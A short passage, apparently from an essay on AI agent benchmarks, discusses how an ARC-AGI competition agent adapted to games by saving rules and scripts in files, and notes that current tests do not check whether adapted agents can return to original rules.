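Adapting to a game doesn't require any lasting change to the model either. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a competition system that scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard without training on the test games. As it played, it saved confirmed rules, rejected hypotheses and reusable scripts in files. Learning a game this way can't overwrite knowledge in the model's weights, but the system could still apply an outdated rule from its files. Bringing back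 an earlier game with different rules would test for this, but ARC-AGI-3 doesn't do so. The Monopoly trials keep each change until the end, so they don't show whether an agent that has adapted can still play the original game.
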